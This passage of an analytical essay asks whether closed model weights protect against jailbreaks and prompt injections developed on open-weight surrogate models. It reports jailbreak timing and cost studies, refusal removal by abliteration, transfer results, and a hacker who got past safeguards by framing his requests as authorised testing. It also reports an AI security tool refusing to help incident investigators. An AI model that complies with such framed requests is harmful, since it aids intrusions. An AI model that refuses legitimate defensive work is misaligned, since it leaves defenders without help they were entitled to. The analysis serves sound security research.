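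Model training has made prompt injections less likely to succeed. According to Anthropic's system card, as cited by Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. This reduction is valuable, but an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day may still meet many injections, and restrictions limit the damage from those that succeed.

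Much of this work falls to the companies that build agents on a closed model, because they decide which tools to connect and when to ask the user for approval. The model's provider can supply safe defaults, but usually can't tell from a request whether a $5,000 payment is routine for that customer.

### How long experts need to break current safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the combined strength of these layers by timing its own experts as they tried to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. On the earlier model, the experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public. On the later one, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, in a series covering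 models released up to October 2025.

Protection also varied by type of request and by provider. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours. A surrogate attack that gets advice on fraud from a closed model is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work for biological weapons.

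These times don't measure transfer, because AISI's experts could query the target and learn from its responses, which someone with only a surrogate can't do. The institute also expects a novice would need far longer than these specialists. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and each figure reflects one team's work on one model. But the fortyfold increase in six months is too large to attribute to day-to-day variation.

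In data from an earlier agent contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI credits the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards. Greater capability can even make attacks easier, partly because a strong model may understand inputs that a weaker classifier in front of it does not.

Results from 2026 measure the difficulty of an attack in money instead of time. FAR.AI's toolkit automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend using it to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost above $14,000. For Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every area tested and $24 for one that worked in cybersecurity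 alone. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

FAR.AI argues that the weaker providers could close most of this gap with defenses that their competitors already use. That seems right for the attacks in its toolkit, which are all of known types. But copying those defenses might not stop a new attack, and the pipeline study shows how quickly a filter's success rate can change when the attack changes.

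The most recent models rely heavily on the safeguards around them. In its September 2026 *System Card*, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single model. Fable is available to the general public and has additional safeguards for high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Even with a perfect surrogate for the underlying model, an attacker targeting Fable would still have to defeat those safeguards.

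## Whether keeping weights closed buys security

Anthropic can put extra safeguards around Claude Fable 5.1 because it runs the model itself. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without those safeguards. This is the core security argument for closed weights. Surrogate attacks seem to undermine it, since an attacker who can develop attacks on an open-weight model may not need the closed model's weights.

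### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

- Without the weights, attackers can't compute the target's gradients or test it in private, so they find fewer attacks that work.
- They can't remove the safeguards built into the model.
- The provider can monitor use, ban accounts, patch weaknesses and withdraw the model.
- The model can do something harmful that attackers can't already get elsewhere.

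People often leave out the last premise, but the conclusion depends on it, because keeping a model's weights closed adds little security if anyone can download an equally dangerous model.

Surrogate attacks challenge only the claim about gradients and private testing. Even with a jailbreak that transfers perfectly, an attacker must send requests to the provider's service, where the provider can see them and act on them. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without that oversight, and can usually remove its refusals too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions one method, abliteration, which alters a model so that it stops refusing. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the counterterrorism journal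 CTC Sentinel, discusses abliteration as a problem for preventing terrorist misuse.

People with the weights can also train new abilities into a model, making it more dangerous than it was at release. A surrogate attack can't do this to a closed model. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss before its release to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to creating biological threats. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. That result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

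Transfer weakens the claim about gradients and private testing more for some attacker goals than for others. Closed weights give little protection against images altered to be misread, which attackers can prepare on public encoders. They still seem to protect well against 2023-style suffixes and machine-optimised injections, which almost never worked on GPT-5. Readable jailbreaks transfer more often, but people can write them without any model's weights, so closing the weights is unlikely to stop them.

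These rates don't measure exactly how much protection closed weights provide. A proper test would compare attackers who have the target's own weights with attackers who have only a surrogate's. Only a provider could run that test on a closed frontier model, and no provider appears to have published one.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is some evidence that attacks which work on an open model can fail on a well-defended closed one. But the attacks were simple and Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so the result can't show how Claude would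 fare against an attacker who put more work into the surrogate.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Engineers now use "security by obscurity" for systems that rely on attackers not knowing the design. Critics say closed AI models rely on it too. They argue that secrecy hides a model's weaknesses without removing them, and that attackers can still find some of those weaknesses using attacks that transfer from open-weight models.

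Model weights would make a poor secret key. A good key is easy to replace, and knowing one doesn't help an attacker find another, but a frontier model is expensive to retrain and may share weaknesses with models that anyone can download.

A provider that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would assume that attackers have an excellent surrogate, or even the weights themselves, and would rely only on defenses that still work in that case. Refusal training does not, because people with the weights can undo it. A rule in an agent's software that requires the user to approve every payment still works if the attacker has the weights but does not control the software.

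Kerckhoffs's principle does not justify publishing the weights, however. It requires a system to remain secure even if its design becomes public. Cryptographers can build ciphers that meet this standard, but nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable language model that does. Publishing a dangerous model would therefore remove one obstacle to misuse without making the model more secure.

Publishing ciphers and ordinary software helps make them more secure, because outsiders find flaws and users then move to a corrected version. Whether this works for open models depends on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and can keep the old version. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a reusable jailbreak can therefore keep working indefinitely. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and so has good reason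 to update.

### Control over access

Providers can also reply that much of their security comes from controlling access to their models, and that this control doesn't have to be secret. A provider can ban abusive users or withdraw unsafe models even if its policy for doing so is public.

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two closed frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all its customers worldwide. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. A developer that had published its weights could not have cut off access this way.

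This control can also harm users. In the same episode, customers who had done nothing wrong abruptly lost a model they might have been relying on. AISI lists protection from such changes among the benefits of open-weight models, which providers can't alter or withdraw once people are using them.

A provider's control over its model still depends on keeping the weights secret, since anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere. A surrogate attack doesn't give the attacker a copy of the weights, so the provider keeps that control, though it may see fewer suspicious queries if the attack was developed on the surrogate.

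Closed weights make strong safeguards possible, but the provider still has to build them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found more than a hundredfold difference in the estimated cost of breaking four leading closed models. A weakly defended closed model may offer little more protection than an open one, although its provider can still improve the defenses later.

### Open relatives of closed models

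Some companies publish open models and sell closed ones. OpenAI has gpt-oss and GPT, and Google has Gemma and Gemini. If the open model shares training data, methods or design with the closed one, it could be an unusually good surrogate.

Results within model families give some reason for concern. Injections prepared on a small Qwen model worked fairly often on much larger ones, and attacks prepared on GPT-5-mini sometimes worked on GPT-5. However, different sizes of the same model may be much more alike than an open model and its maker's closed flagship. Outsiders don't know how much gpt-oss and GPT-5 have in common.

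*ContextualJailbreak* appears to be the only published study to measure how well attacks transfer from an open-weight model to a closed model from the same developer. Its attacks from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5. No comparable test of attacks from Gemma on Gemini appears to exist.

The equal rates don't rule out an effect of shared lineage, because Gemini 3 Flash might be easier to attack in general. A fair test would prepare attacks on both open models and try them on both closed ones. Let *T*(*a* → *b*) be the share of attacks prepared on model *a* that work on model *b*. The quantity of interest is then

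*L* = [*T*(gpt-oss → GPT) − *T*(gpt-oss → Gemini)] − [*T*(Gemma → GPT) − *T*(Gemma → Gemini)].

If GPT is easier to attack than Gemini, both brackets rise by the same amount, so the effect cancels. If gpt-oss produces better attacks than Gemma, both terms in the first bracket rise, and that effect cancels too. The result is the extra success that attacks have against models from the surrogate's own family, summed over the two families.

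As an invented example, suppose that attacks from gpt-oss work 60% of the time on GPT and 40% on Gemini, while attacks from Gemma work 45% of the time on GPT and 55% on Gemini. *L* is then 20 − (−10) = 30 percentage points, or an average advantage of 15 points for attacking a relative. (This assumes that the effects simply add up, which is less realistic when success rates are close to 0 or 100%.)

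The published result gives only the first bracket, 70% − 70% = 0. With only 40 conversations replayed, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. The second bracket is unknown, so there is no good estimate of how much gpt-oss endangers GPT models in particular.

Wallace and colleagues tested for a different risk, the harm that people could do with gpt-oss itself. A release review that also considered surrogate attacks would have to compare gpt-oss with the open models attackers already had. Releasing gpt-oss makes GPT models more vulnerable to transferred attacks only if it is a better surrogate than Qwen, Llama and other existing open models for at least some of those attacks.

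Attacks that make a model misread an image don't seem to require a surrogate that shares the target's lineage. Attacks prepared on public versions of CLIP, which OpenAI first published in 2021, misled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more often than OpenAI's own GPT-5.4. Attackers already have these encoders, so limits on new open-weight releases would not stop this kind of attack.

Distillation can also make models resemble each other, but it is often unclear how much of it has taken place. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lags on difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI's Dean Ball, quoted in Lawfare, did not think that K3's performance could "be explained away by distillation". No published study appears to have measured whether attacks prepared on K3 transfer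 unusually well to the closed models it may have been distilled from.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone who wants harmful help doesn't have to attack a closed model if an open one can provide it. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open models were behind closed ones in hacking ability. It matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance and measured the time between their release dates.

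AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 connected machines, and the attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

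On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. AISI's internal tests in 2025 found gaps of six to ten months.

| Open model | Evaluator and test | Closed models with similar performance | Gap as reported |
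|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | not named | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, combined cyber index | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

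The last row comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch counted back from October 2026 while AISI compared release dates, so the row does not show that the gap widened again after GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. GPT-5.4 came out in March and GPT-5.5 in April. Measured between releases, the gap was therefore about four to six months, similar to AISI's figure. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

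Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests on the open models. GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

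A simple calculation shows how the gap affects the value of a surrogate attack. Suppose that an open model gives an attacker help worth *O*, a closed model would give help worth *C*, and the surrogate attack has a probability *s* of getting that help. If the attack fails, the attacker can go back to the open model. The average gain from trying is then

*s* × (*C* − *O*),

which has to be worth more than the effort and the risk of getting caught. If open models catch up halfway, the gain also falls by half. For routine hacking, *C* − *O* may already be so small that an attack on a closed model isn't worth the trouble.

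The gap is much larger on some difficult tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

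An attacker who needs these abilities has a much stronger reason to target a closed model. But the best-defended providers guard such abilities most heavily, so *s* may be lowest where *C* − *O* is highest. The exception is a provider with a highly capable model and weak safeguards. A surrogate attack would be most useful there, though the attacker might not need one.

The figures are also a limited guide to real attacks, because the simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The networks contain weaknesses that make an attack possible, and Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. The gap could be quite different for biological weapons or fraud.

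### When the victim chooses the model

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker can't choose the model. If a company's email assistant runs on Claude, an attacker who wants to hijack it has to find an injection that works on Claude. An equally capable open-weight model is useful only for practicing the attack. Keeping weights closed could therefore still help protect against prompt injection even if open models caught up with closed ones.

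If the company chose an open-weight model instead, an attacker who knew this could download the same model and practise attacks on it in private. The surrogate would then differ from the target mainly in any extra training or filters the company had added.

Not every open model is easy to hijack. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent that handled simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly available attacks, chose the best one for each situation in advance, and never hijacked the model. CAISI also used an automated search that adapted its attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out against it longer than the other open models tested, but not as long as the closed US models.

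The automated search covered only one type of attack and one harmful task, so the ranking is tentative. CAISI also tested the closed models with their safeguards on, so the results can't be used to separate the protection due to training from that due to filters. For a company that wants to avoid prompt injection, a model's measured resistance is probably a better guide than whether its weights are open.

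### Evidence from real misuse

Real attackers have often succeeded without a surrogate. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS learned how he worked from files he had left on a compromised machine. He presented his requests as authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

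The case weakens the argument for closed weights for reasons unrelated to transfer. The providers could have monitored and stopped this hacker, but their safeguards barely hindered him. Uren explains that legitimate security work and criminal hacking can look identical without more information about the user. He thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. Both models in the case predate the stricter cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.

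Providers also publish reports on misuse they have detected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and describes attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes cases of romance scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI also says in its cybersecurity plan that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm.

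Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the operations involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

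There appears to be no publicly documented case of a real attacker preparing an attack on an open model and then using it successfully against a closed one. The known examples come from researchers.

That is only weak evidence that attackers don't use this method. A provider sees the jailbreak but usually can't tell whether the attacker developed it on an open model, copied it from a forum or wrote it by hand. To find out, investigators would probably need access to the attacker's machine, as OALABS had. Prompt injections are even harder to trace because the attacker may have no account with the provider. Still, a hacker who can get what he wants by describing his work as authorised has little reason to prepare a surrogate attack.

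### The dispute over irreversible release

AISI's main concern about dangerous open models is that nobody can reverse a release. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Anthropic used this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which the researchers consider comparable at building complete exploits, followed within about five months, so the defenders' head start was useful but short. A surrogate attack could shorten it further only if attackers could also reach the closed model, which restricted access made difficult.

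Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks some people exaggerated the danger. He argued in an earlier post, which he revisits in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more cyberattacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of disaster. As evidence, he pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

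Disclosures of many serious software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is "nervous about it", and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word. He also describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox. He notes that finding such a flaw is only one step in a real attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the site.

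The October disclosures are inconclusive. Defenders were also using AI to find flaws, so a rise in disclosures may partly mean that more flaws are getting fixed. Lambert's evidence from the first month is also limited, because attackers may need longer to carry out successful operations with a new model, and victims may take months to notice.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argues that open models are necessary for defense. His company hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Wolf's account in the *Financial Times*, summarised by Bao (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by about 700 AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise. A commercial security tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code refused to help with parts of the investigation because it couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.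 The team completed its work with an open-weight model that Nvidia had developed from GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face could set its own guardrails on that model.

Wolf wants developers to share their safety research and to build open models for defenders before the next attack. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Research on transfer supports part of this argument, because much of what researchers know about why attacks transfer comes from experiments that required access to weights. Some of AISI's own safety research also required that access.

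The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that broad safeguards can obstruct defenders. The solution may not have to be an open-weight model, because a closed provider could give verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions. Arranging this access takes time, which an investigator may not have during an attack. But a model that lets users choose its guardrails will also help attackers, who can run it without any.

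Both sides have commercial motives. Lawfare cites an Axios source "close to the Trump administration" who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Their security arguments may still be right, but the lobbying is a reason to give more weight to tests by AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studies should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already cause with closed models and older technology such as web search. They found that the research available at the time was not good enough to estimate this for many kinds of misuse. They also acknowledged that developers can't withdraw a released model or monitor its use.

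Most new open-weight releases probably add little to the risk of surrogate attacks, because attackers already have many models to practise on. A release would matter more if it closely resembled a closed model or a provider's private safeguard classifier. The added risk from direct misuse can be much larger, since a new open model may give attackers abilities that no earlier open model had.

### US policy since 2024

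The US government took a similar approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models at that time. The NTIA did not rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The models the NTIA considered were far less capable than those of 2026. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged developers to release open models.

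In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House showed AI companies a framework for these reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) report that the reviews are voluntary and exclude US companies' open-weight models. China's state news agency Xinhua (2026) adds that the reviews apply to closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

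The exemption makes sense if the government cares mainly about the most capable models, since closed US models are still ahead. It fits less well with AISI's concern about irreversible release. A provider can restrict or withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem, but reviewing an open model is useful mainly before anyone has downloaded it. The framework also does nothing about the leading Chinese open models, which American attackers can download too.

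*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and it remained unclear which models it covered.
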